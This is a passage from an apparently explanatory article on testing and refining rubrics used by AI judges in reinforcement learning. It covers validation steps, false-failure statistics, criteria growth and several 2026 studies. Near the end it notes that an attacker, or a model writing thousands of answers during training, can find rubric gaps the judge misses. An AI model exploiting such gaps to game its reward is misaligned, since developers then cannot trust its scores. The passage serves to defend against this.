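2. Include good answers that take different approaches, as well as bad ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes three kinds of bad answer that suit most tasks: one that never gives the requested answer, one that is fluent but off the subject, and one that is plausible but wrong.
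3. Score the hidden answers with the old and new rubrics, using judges from more than one company.
4. Report the share of good answers that pass and the share of bad answers that fail separately. If 90% of the test answers are bad, a rubric that fails everything is 90% accurate.
5. Accept the revision only if it catches more bad answers without failing noticeably more good ones, under every judge. Otherwise keep the old rubric.
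6. Record where each criterion came from, and require a person to approve any change to one that an expert wrote.

A test of a new criterion needs enough good answers to show whether the criterion occasionally fails them by mistake. If it wrongly fails 5% of good answers, a test with ten good answers has a 40% chance of revealing the problem, while a test with 59 has a 95% chance.

Smaller changes are also easier to check. Fan and Yoon let a model propose at most one clarification at a time, and forbid it to add a requirement or change a weight. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) bases changes on experts' comments about real answers, and adds a criterion only where those comments reveal a gap in the rubric.

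### Whether adding criteria can ever finish

If every newly discovered fault led to a new criterion, the rubric would never be complete, because an answer can be wrong in endless ways. In *Rubricon*, two rounds of refinement made rubrics 19% to 82% longer on average, depending on the benchmark, even though each round also removed some criteria. The growth was useful, because the refined rubrics produced scores closer to those from expert rubrics, but the second round still added 26% to 41% more criteria before pruning.

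Huynh, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, found that more complex rubrics tended to reduce agreement between people and AI judges, while representative examples and extra context increased it. Adding an example to an existing criterion may therefore be better than adding a new criterion.

Repairs don't have to make a rubric much longer. As RubricArmor's accuracy on JudgeBench rose, the average number of criteria increased only from 4.36 to 4.66. The improvement levelled off after the first few rounds, and Hasanbeig and colleagues' repair process for spreadsheets also settled within two rounds for nearly every rubric. A repairer can often broaden an existing criterion to cover a class of faults. For example, "does not give a wrong location for Paris" covers every wrong continent.

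But such a process stops when its attacker runs out of successful attacks. A stronger attacker may find others, and so may a model that writes thousands of answers during training. Broad criteria leave more to the judge, so they cover only the faults that the judge can recognise. Methods such as Rubric Dropout, which hides some criteria at each training step, can still help after a repair because some gaps will remain.

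Developers can reasonably stop adding criteria when new ones no longer improve results on the hidden answers. They should repeat the test with fresh answers whenever the judge, the kind of task or the model being scored changes.
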